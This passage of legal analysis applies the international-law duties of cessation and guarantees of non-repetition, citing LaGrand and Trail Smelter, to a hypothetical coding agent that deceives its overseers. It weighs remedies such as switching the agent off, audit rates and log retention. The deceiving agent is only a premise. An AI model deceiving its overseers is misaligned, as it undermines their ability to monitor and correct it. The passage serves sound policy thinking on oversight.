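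In international law, the remedy would be directed at a state. The United Nations' *Article 30. Cessation and non-repetition*, presented with the International Law Commission's commentary, sets out two duties of a state responsible for a wrongful act. The state must stop the act if it is continuing and, if circumstances require, offer assurances or guarantees that it won't happen again. Stopping can mean refraining from something, such as supporting the contras, or doing something, such as releasing the hostages in Tehran.

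According to the commentary, proportionality limits the duty to restore things to how they were, but not the duty to stop. So a state in breach of a red line couldn't keep a deceptive agent running by arguing that withdrawing it would harm customers more than its deception was harming anyone.

A breach can be stopped only if it is continuing or is part of a series that may go on. Under the developer rule, which covers only training, the breach may be over when training ends, leaving nothing to stop even though the agent is still deceiving people. Under the system rule, every new deception of an overseer is a further breach, which can be stopped by switching the agent off or repairing it. Drafters who preferred the developer rule could close this gap by also prohibiting the use of any system trained in breach of it.

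Guarantees of non-repetition can be general or very specific. In the *LaGrand* case (2001), the United States admitted it had failed to tell two German brothers, whom Arizona later executed, about their right to contact their consulate. The International Court of Justice accepted an American commitment to carry out specific measures as sufficient assurance, and let the United States choose how to remedy any future breach.

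The arbitrators in the *Trail Smelter* case went into much more detail. Fumes from a privately owned smelter in British Columbia had damaged farms and forests across the border in Washington State. In 1941 the arbitrators held Canada responsible and set rules for operating the smelter. They limited its sulphur emissions according to the weather and required instruments to record the conditions. A similar order for the coding agent could require the developer's home state to enforce a minimum audit rate and make the developer keep its logs. The order would also have to specify what happens to the agent that customers are already using.
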